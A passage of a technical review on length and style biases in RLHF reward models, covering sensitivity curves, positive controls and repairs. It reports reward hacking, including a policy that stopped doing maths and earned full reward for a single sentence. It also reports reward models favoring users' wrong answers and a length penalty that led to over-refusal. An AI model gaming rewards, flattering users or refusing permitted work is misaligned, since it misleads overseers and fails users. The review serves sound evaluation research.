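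Some of the penalty on the verbose answers may be justified, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the fairly small model that wrote them, could have introduced faulty steps. Repeating the test with a stronger rewriter and checking every step of the longer solutions would show how much of the 25 points remains.

*One Bias After Another* also tested hedging by putting a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before an answer. All five models preferred wrong answers without the hedge, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points when the correct answer had one. A hedge should lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of an incorrect one, but in these tests hedging lowered both.

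Reward models also sometimes favored agreement with the user over correctness. When the test added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that the models otherwise got right, the models favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

### How much of the length bias is real?

Reber and colleagues suggested that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. But Cai and colleagues found rising scores on rewritten answers, and *One Bias After Another* found large effects in both directions. The three studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the results.

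| | Reber and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | *One Bias After Another* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models | Three public models, one of them built to correct biases | Small models trained on little data, without correction | One older public model and four newer ones from curated data |
| Edit | GPT-4o makes the answer longer, often with the same points in more words | Three lengths with the same meaning, possibly with added detail | Maths solutions expanded from 171 words to 477 on average |
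| Quantity | Average difference between two rewrites | Scores at three lengths | Accuracy against a wrong answer |
| Effect of length | Much smaller than in a naive comparison | Rising | Rising for one model, falling for four |

The results probably depend a good deal on which models are tested. Reward models trained on raw human choices may favor longer responses, while newer ones trained on curated data may have no such bias or even favor shorter ones.

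The results also depend on the size and kind of edit. A reward model's score could stay the same with the 45 or so words that GPT-4o added to the answer about stretching and still change sharply with 300. And since padding and added detail should produce different curves, a rise in Cai and colleagues' curve and a near-zero effect in Reber and colleagues' data could both be correct for the same model.

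Finally, the studies estimate different quantities. Reber and colleagues average the score differences, but accuracy and the flip rule of Kim and colleagues also depend on the size of the original lead. If a model scores right answers only slightly above wrong ones, a small penalty for length can lower its accuracy by many points.

The table of five models strongly supports Reber and colleagues' criticism of the naive method, since four of the models have positive pooled correlations but penalize verbose answers in the controlled test. Zhao and colleagues try to remove the relation between length and reward, but they also acknowledge that length and human preference may truly be correlated, because people often like more detail and sometimes ask for it.

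The evidence so far suggests that length bias is real in some models and absent or reversed in others, and that correlations nearly always mismeasure it. The claim that it is mainly an artefact is therefore too general. DeBERTa's accuracy rises by 34 points when only the correct answer gets longer, and little besides length or the style that comes with it could explain the rise. In the controlled pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models chose the longer version far more often than people did. To settle how large the bias is, someone would have to run the same padding and detail ladders on all of these models and report each effect as a share of the model's own score gap between right and wrong answers.

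### Positive controls in process reward models

A flat curve is reassuring only if the reward model's score changes when some other attribute is varied. A positive control, which is an attribute that should change the score, tests this. Some of the clearest examples come from process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, used GPT-4o to make eight kinds of edit to maths solutions or their questions, then scored the results with two 7-billion-parameter process reward models. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average change in score.

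| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More verbose | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Less verbose | No | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | No | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different numbers in the question | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| A false assumption in the reasoning | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| A different question | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
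| No question | Yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Making a solution more verbose changes Qwen's score about 1% as much as changing the numbers does, and Skywork's about 7% as much. At least on average, both models would pass a flatness test that used changing the numbers as the control and set the tolerance at 10% of its effect.

Skywork's scores fell when the solutions got longer and when they got shorter. They also fell when the solutions were rephrased, a control that isn't meant to change the length, so this small drop probably comes mostly or entirely from the rewriting itself.

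In the control with different numbers, Tiwari and colleagues changed the numbers in the question but left the solution unchanged, so a model can pass by detecting the mismatch without checking any arithmetic. Adding a false assumption to the reasoning is a better test of logic, and it lowered Skywork's score by only 0.15. A tester who used only the changed numbers would have missed this weakness.

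These figures have two problems. Tiwari and colleagues inspected by hand only the edits that changed a score by more than 0.5, and dropped those with flaws. This selection can make harmless edits appear to change scores less than they do. Their description of the charts also conflicts with their averages. They write that Skywork reliably penalizes a different question and Qwen largely misses it, but the average score drop is larger for Qwen.

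#### When repetition raises the score

*EST-PRM* reports much larger effects of extra length. It inserted sentences such as "Let me restate what we have so far" into solutions and counted how often the score rose by more than 10%. It also reordered steps where the logic allowed and added confident words such as "clearly". The test covered 4,687 solutions, some correct and some with a deliberate error.

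| Process reward model | Restated steps | Reordered steps | Confident words | Original correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% | 0.434 |
| DeepSeek-Math | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% | 0.395 |
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% | 0.381 |
| Skywork | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% | 0.412 |
| RLHFlow | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 0.100 |

Tiwari and colleagues found that verbosity hardly moved Qwen's score, but in *EST-PRM* restated steps raised it in almost half of the solutions. One likely reason is the way each study combined the scores of the steps. *EST-PRM* took their mean. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and the tester adds m restatements with an average score of s, the mean changes by

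m/(k + m) · (s − r)

If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, their mean is 0.75. Adding four restatements that score 0.95 each raises the mean to 0.85, an increase of 13%. Tiwari and colleagues instead used the lowest step score for Qwen. In this example, the lowest score stays at 0.3 however many harmless restatements the tester adds, as long as they don't change the scores of the other steps. Repetition can therefore raise the overall score from the same trained reward model or leave it unchanged, depending on how the step scores are combined. Testers should combine them the way the training run will.

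The inflation rate counts only relative rises of more than 10%, so it includes a rise from 0.05 to 0.06 but not one from 0.90 to 0.98. It also ignores falls. With Math-Shepherd, restating steps produced an inflation rate of 22.4%, even though the average score fell by 0.027. The restatements still reduced the correlation between score and correctness by 0.128, compared with 0.012 for neutral filler.

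RLHFlow's inflation rates were below 3% throughout, which makes it look like the most robust of the five models, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with correctness on the unedited solutions. A model that gave every solution the same score would have inflation rates of zero and be useless. A good reward model's scores should stay the same when an edit doesn't matter and change when it does, so either result means little without the other.

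A sensitivity curve that is flat on ordinary solutions may also stop being flat once a language model is trained on the scores. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult school maths competition, with rewards from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Skywork. The average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers never passed about 4%. On new problems, the model's solutions scored 0.246 before training and 0.641 after. Rephrasing the trained model's solutions without changing the maths lowered the score to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain.

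Rephrasing had lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only 0.02 points on the larger Skywork model. The two sizes of Skywork model may differ, but training also pushes a language model toward whichever phrasings score unusually well, and those may be rare in the solutions a tester starts from. With Qwen as the reward model, the language model stopped doing maths. It wrote only one sentence, saying it would solve the problem step by step, and received a reward of 1.0.

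## Using the curve to check a repaired model and predict training effects

A developer who finds an unwanted slope in a length curve can retrain the reward model or correct its scores. Measuring the curve again will show whether the slope is gone. The developer also needs other measurements to check whether the repair damaged something else and to predict how a language model trained on the new scores will behave.

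The procedure below combines the methods of the earlier sections with recommendations from *Reward Bias Substitution*.

1. Before the repair, write down the expected curves for padding, for useful detail, for a positive control such as factual errors, and for at least two attributes that the repair does not target. For a length repair, expressed confidence and agreement with the user are good choices.
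2. Build fresh ladders on new prompts, using a method that played no part in the repair. If a language model wrote the training pairs, for example, add or remove the padding by rule.
3. Score the same ladders with the original model and the repaired one.
4. Divide each curve by that model's own score gap between right and wrong answers, then compare the two models prompt by prompt.
5. Accept the repair only if the padding curve passes the flatness test, the score still falls with factual errors, and the untreated curves have moved by less than the tolerance.

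Fresh ladders matter because a retrained model may have learned to recognise one rewriter's filler and still reward everyone else's.

Step 4 guards against a repair that merely shrinks the scores. *One Bias After Another* found that its corrections generally narrowed the average score gap between better and worse responses. Suppose a repair multiplies every score by 0.2. A padding curve that reached +1.0 now reaches +0.2 and looks nearly flat, but the gap between right and wrong answers has also dropped, from 1.5 to 0.3. Padding still raises the score two thirds as much as correctness does. In training, multiplying the scores by 0.2 has the same effect as multiplying β by 5, so the language model stays closer to its starting point in both good and bad respects.

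### Subtracting a fitted length effect

The cheapest repair leaves the reward model alone and corrects its scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, collect scored responses and fit a smooth curve b(L) that gives the typical score at each length L. They then subtract the fitted effect from every score difference:

corrected difference = [R(x,A) − R(x,B)] − [b(L_A) − b(L_B)]

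The fit uses locally weighted regression, which draws a short line around each length and gives more weight to responses close to that length. Across 33 reward models, the correction raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark by an average of 3.11 points. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

Huang and colleagues assume that the true difference in quality between two responses averages zero whatever their lengths. But longer answers often do contain more, as Hu and colleagues found, so b(L) mixes the bias with credit that long answers have earned. The correction also depends on length alone, which means that it lowers the padding curve and the detail curve by the same amount. In this invented example, the fitted effect is larger than the effect of padding:

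| | 100 words | 200 words | 400 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted effect b(L), relative to 100 words | 0 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Padding curve before | 0 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Padding curve after | 0 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Detail curve before | 0 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Detail curve after | 0 | +0.3 | +0.4 |

The repair has turned a mild preference for padding into a stronger penalty and removed two thirds of the credit for useful detail at 400 words. It flattens the padding curve only if b(L) happens to match the original padding curve. A tester who has measured a padding curve could subtract that curve instead. This would flatten the average effect of padding and keep the credit that detail receives beyond the effect of its length, but it is an extension of the published method.

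### Fitting the length effect during training

Zhao and colleagues build the correction into the reward model. They first train an ordinary model, bias included. They then add a small network that receives only the number of tokens in a response and outputs a value b. Training alternates between the two every eight steps:

- the small network learns to maximise |ρ(R, b)|
- the reward model learns to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss plus |ρ(R, b)|

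Here ρ is the Pearson correlation across a batch of responses. The small network can learn any smooth relation between length and reward, so the method can handle a curve that rises and then flattens. Correlation does not depend on scale, so the network learns the shape of the length effect but not its size.

The test data came from Anthropic's preference comparisons. The table gives the accuracy of reward models built on two language models, according to which answer people preferred.

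| Reward model | People preferred the longer answer | People preferred the shorter answer | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, repaired | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, standard | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma2-9B, repaired | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

The repair narrowed the difference between the first two columns from 24 points to 8 for Qwen and from 33 to 3 for Gemma, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. It also improved the answers that the models selected from eight candidates per prompt. Their length-controlled win rate, which adjusts statistically for differences in length, rose from 68.3% to 72.6% for Qwen and from 62.9% to 66.7% for Gemma. Both were compared against the language model before any preference training. When Zhao and colleagues instead used the reward models to label training pairs, the resulting language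 models wrote much shorter answers, averaging 174 tokens instead of 254 for Qwen.

We can't infer from these figures that the padding curve is flat, because the extra loss pushes the correlation toward zero across ordinary responses, in which length and content vary together. A reward model can lower that correlation in two ways. It can keep rewarding useful detail and offset this with a penalty for length itself, which would make the padding curve fall. Or it can stop rewarding detail, which would leave both the padding curve and the detail curve flat. Testing the model on one padding ladder and one detail ladder would distinguish the two cases.

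### Removing a direction from the internal state

*One Bias After Another* edits the hidden state h, the long list of numbers from which the last layer of a reward model computes the score. The method averages h over verbose correct solutions to maths problems, subtracts the average over concise ones, and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for verbosity. The repair removes the part of h that lies along p:

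h′ = h − α(p·h)p

With α = 1, it removes all of that part. If the last layer is linear with weights w, as in most reward models, the effect on the sensitivity curve follows directly:

S′(l) = S(l) − α(w·p) × the average of p·(h_l − h_ref)

The size of the correction depends on how far the extra words move the hidden state along p, not on how many there are. The method can therefore treat padding and detail differently, which a subtraction based on word count cannot. But the verbose solutions used to compute p were mostly elaborations of the concise ones, so the curve should be flattest when responses are lengthened by elaboration. It may keep some of its slope when they are lengthened only by repetition.

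The repair cut the pooled rank correlation between score and length from 0.611 to 0.067 for the old DeBERTa model, which favors long answers. It raised the correlation from 0.267 to 0.305 for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Llama. This increase was in the right direction because the Skywork model had been penalizing verbose correct answers.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. *One Bias After Another* counts this as no meaningful loss, but its threshold was 5 points, about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. When the same technique targeted agreement with the user, it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other loss, so a flat curve for agreement would have come at the expense of correct answers.

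### Training on controlled pairs

Kim and colleagues retrain the reward model on the pairs described earlier. Their stated goal is a score that hardly changes with length L but does change with content C:

∂R/∂L ≈ 0 while ∂R/∂C ≠ 0

The curve should be flat for padding but not for a positive control. The two responses in each training pair are roughly the same length, on the reasoning that any preference between them must then come from content.

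That reasoning has a gap. Suppose the score is the sum of a quality term q and a length term b(L). For two responses of equal length,

[q_A + b(L)] − [q_B + b(L)] = q_A − q_B

The length term b(L) cancels when two responses have equal length, just as f(x) cancels when they answer the same prompt. Training on such pairs doesn't reward a length bias, but it doesn't directly reduce an existing one either. A biased model could therefore keep part of its slope after retraining on them, though the bias may weaken because q and b share a network and the lengths match only roughly. Training the model to score the same content equally at different lengths would act on b(L) directly.

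The DynaCF method of Liu and colleagues uses controlled versions only to decide how much each original pair should count. At each training step it replaces the preferred response with versions stripped of surface features, and records how far the lead over the rejected response moves and how often the ranking flips:

s = average |change in lead| + μ × share of flips

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

A pair whose ranking depends heavily on surface features gets as little as a tenth of the normal weight. But one response's lead over the other is measured in raw score units, so a change of 0.9 points reduces the weight to its minimum whether the original lead was 1 point or 10. Reducing the weight of misleading pairs also doesn't give the model evidence against the bias, so the curve should become flatter but not completely flat.

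The benchmark results fit that expectation. RM-Bench has easy pairs, in which the right answer also has the more attractive style, and hard pairs, in which the wrong answer does.

| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Weight of style relative to correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, standard | 91.3% | 41.3% | 135% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard | 90.3% | 49.8% | 101% |
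| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% | 85% |

The last column converts the accuracies to log-odds and splits them into a part for correctness and a part for style, using the same rough method as the earlier example with three styles of answer. Style lost some influence but still counts nearly as much as correctness. The timing of the measurement also matters. When Liu and colleagues computed the weights only once, before training, the smaller model's overall accuracy was 66.4%, below the 69.0% from ordinary training. Recomputing them throughout training gave 73.1%.

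### Fair or merely uninformative?

A repair might also flatten the length curve by leaving the model as uninformative as RLHFlow, the weakest of the process reward models in the previous section. Kim and colleagues report that length-controlled accuracy rose from 0.249 to 0.493 after retraining, and that the average on RewardBench was 0.506. The rise in length-controlled accuracy is less impressive than it looks because 0.493 is only about chance level.

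Guessing between two responses is right half the time. The original model's score of 0.249 means that it rated the wrong answer higher about three times in four, as a strong length bias would make it do if the better answer tended to be shorter. The retrained model scored 0.493, which is about the same as guessing. It no longer consistently favours the wrong answer, but this test gives no evidence that it can identify the better one.

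The RewardBench score of 0.506 could reflect chance performance or a modest but real success, depending on which version of the benchmark it comes from, and Kim and colleagues cite both. The original RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so random guessing would usually score between 0.48 and 0.52. In RewardBench 2, most questions offer four responses, so guessing would score about 0.25.

Their training experiment is better evidence that the scores still carry information. They used PPO to train a 3-billion-parameter language model and compared its answers with those of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The length-controlled win rate was 17.0% before PPO, 19.0% after PPO with the standard reward model and 37.2% after PPO with a retrained one. Training on scores unrelated to quality would be unlikely to double the win rate. However, the answers also became shorter, and length-controlled win rates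 still depend somewhat on length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a case in which changing only the requested length moved one model's rate between 23% and 29%. An effect of that size could explain part of the 18-point difference between the two reward models, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

The retrained model probably kept some ability to judge content, but these results don't establish that it became fair. A more direct test would be to score a series of responses with increasing factual error and check that the scores fall.

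DynaCF's smaller model also scores exactly 50.0% on the hard pairs, but for a different reason. It gets 91.1% of the easy pairs right, so it is not guessing. On the hard pairs, style and correctness affect its scores about equally in opposite directions, so their effects cancel out. A model that detects neither would also score 50%, and only a second test, in which style and correctness favor the same response, can distinguish the two cases.

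### A near-zero correlation and a worse length effect

*Reward Bias Substitution* tested two of these repairs, Huang and colleagues' subtraction and the removal of a direction, by using the repaired models to select answers. A small language model wrote 64 candidates for each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts and 807 school maths problems, and each of five reward models selected the candidate it scored highest.

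On AlpacaEval, the subtraction reduced the usual measure, the pooled correlation between score and length, from 0.316 to nearly zero (0.037), averaged in absolute value over the five models. But selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and the results within prompts were different. The win rates below compare the answers chosen by the repaired model with those chosen by the original.

| Reward model | Correlation within prompts: original | After subtraction | After removing a direction | Win rate, subtraction | Win rate, direction |
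|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute, 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen, 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

In three of the four newer models, the subtraction strengthened the relation between length and score, but now in favor of short answers. On the maths problems, the relation grew stronger in all four, but in favor of long answers. The share of correct answers among a model's choices on these problems fell most for the Allen Institute's model, from 71.5% to 67.9%.

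The unknown quantity f(x) offers a likely explanation for the opposite signs. A pooled fit mixes two slopes, the slope of score against length within prompts and the slope between prompts, which includes f(x). For a straight-line fit, if v is the share of the variation in length that lies within prompts, subtracting the pooled slope leaves

remaining slope within prompts = (1 − v) × (slope within − slope between)

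If prompts that need long answers get high scores, the slope between prompts is steep, and the subtraction overcorrects. This would produce the negative correlations on AlpacaEval. In maths, hard problems probably lead to long solutions with low scores. The slope between prompts is then negative, and subtracting it adds a preference for length. Subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting removes f(x) and avoids both errors.

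Removing a direction worked better overall, raising the win rate for four of the five models. But after this repair, the Allen Institute's model had the second-smallest remaining correlation and by far the worst win rate, 46.2%. Even the within-prompt correlation, which is the right one to use, did not predict whether the selected answers would improve. The changes in win rate are small, and the caution about length-controlled win rates applies to them too, but the drop in maths accuracy doesn't depend on that measure.

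### From the slope of a curve to the length of the answers

A sensitivity curve describes scores on responses that the tester chose, but training changes which responses the language model produces. The size of this change depends on the slope of the curve, on β and on how much the model's answers vary before training.

Suppose the answers to a prompt have normally distributed lengths with standard deviation s, and the score rises by a per word. At the optimum of the training objective, the average length has risen by

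a · s² / β

With a = 0.001 (0.1 points per 100 words), s = 50 words and β = 0.05, the answers become 50 words longer, which is one standard deviation. With a slope five times as steep, they become 250 words longer. If they averaged 200 words at the start, they now average 450, and a ladder that stopped at 400 words does not measure scores at that length. The calculation assumes that the slope stays constant, whereas real length curves tend to flatten. The calculation is still useful for choosing the range of a ladder, which should extend past the length that training could plausibly reach.

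The same algebra covers other attributes. If an attribute such as expressed confidence varies together with length in the starting model's answers, rewarding length shifts it by

cov(length, confidence) · a / β

where cov is the covariance, which is positive if long answers tend to be the confident ones. Removing the reward for length removes this shift as well. A repair can therefore change how confident, agreeable or accurate the trained model becomes, although it changed only the slope for length.

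*Reward Bias Substitution* proves this point for responses with three properties, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, the reward model's score is the sum of all three, and a perfect repair removes length from the sum. The proof considers four starting language models that differ only in how the three properties are correlated in their answers.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Effect of the repair after training | Outcome |
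|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | Quality rises, confidence unchanged | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Quality rises, confidence falls | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | Slightly positive | Quality falls slightly, confidence falls | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | Quality falls, confidence unchanged | Overcorrection |

The reward model and the repair are the same in all four rows, so any test on a fixed set of responses must give the same result for each row, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. This includes benchmark accuracy and sensitivity curves for any number of attributes.

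### Five outcomes of a repair

The paper classifies repairs by comparing a language model trained on the original scores with one trained on the repaired scores. The comparison covers changes in true quality and in unwanted attributes that the repair did not target.

| Type | Change in true quality | Change in untargeted attributes |
|---|---|---|
| R0, successful repair | Rises | None (or some, in a "contaminated" variant) |
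| R1, bias substitution | Falls or stays the same | Some |
| R2, overcorrection | Falls | None |
| R3, no effect | Stays the same | None |
| R4, dependence on the test data | The type changes when the developer fits the repair on different data | |

The label "bias substitution" also covers cases where no new bias replaces the length bias. A change in either direction counts, so a repair that made the language model less flattering without improving its answers would fall under R1. In the third row of the proof, the reward model favors confidence exactly as much as before, but the language model's confidence falls because it was a side effect of long answers. Shortening answers would raise confidence only if short answers were more confident, which is plausible because hedging takes words.

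*Reward Bias Substitution* tested that case by training a 3-billion-parameter language model on the scores of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork Llama model, minus a penalty of λ points per 100 tokens. It used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt, and repeated the training four times for each value of λ.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
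| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned after pushback | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With the largest penalty, the model gave shorter answers, was wrong more often and expressed slightly more certainty. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty worked without side effects.

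The harm is clearer than its cause. Training without a penalty had lengthened the answers by only 12 tokens, so there was little length bias to remove, and a large penalty was likely to overcorrect. Stated confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, though the interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is wide (29% to 52%). The paper acknowledges that it did not test whether the reward model's higher scores for confident answers caused the rise in confidence. It classifies the result under R1, and the result fits that definition. But part of the harm may have occurred because the model no longer writes enough to get an answer right.

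A length penalty can also change other attributes. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, Miao and colleagues found that a language model trained with one began refusing requests out of excessive caution. The paper also analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were on average 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore encourage flattery. In the GRPO runs, the rate at which the model gave up correct answers under pressure did not change significantly, but this is a different kind of agreeableness.

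### What to measure besides the curve

A counterpart to the proof shows that measuring true quality and the untargeted attributes in the trained models' outputs is enough to tell the outcomes apart. Best-of-N selection approximates this measurement with the least computation. The tester lets the original and the repaired model choose from the same candidates, then compares the chosen answers for length, stated confidence, agreement with the user, formatting and quality. The judge of quality should not share the reward model's criteria, or it will reward the same faults. Because the outcome depends on the starting model, *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends using at least two starting models from different families.

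We can also estimate what the fully trained model would produce by sampling answers from the starting model and weighting each one by e^(R/β), normalized within each prompt. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the starting model rarely writes. If scores within a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 and β is 0.05, the weights are so uneven that 64 answers carry about as much information as one.

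A short training run tests more than sampling does because it can produce answers that no sample contained. Its outputs can also be used to build a second round of ladders, which test the reward model in the range where it will be used. This second round extends the published work, and it is worth doing because the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues suggests that training can undo a flat curve.

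If quality falls after a repair, the developer can try weaker versions of it. For a repair that subtracts the fitted effect, this means subtracting only a share c of the effect, with c between 0 and 1, and measuring quality at each value. If some value of c gives higher quality than the original reward model, removing part of the effect helps, but the full repair removed too much. If none does, the repair was removing something that made the answers better.

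*Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed 30 published repairs and found none that reported enough to rule out both overcorrection and a shift to other attributes. Twelve showed better results in outputs after training or selection but did not track the untargeted attributes. Even a complete set of measurements covers only the attributes the tester chose, and a language model in training can exploit one the tester left out.
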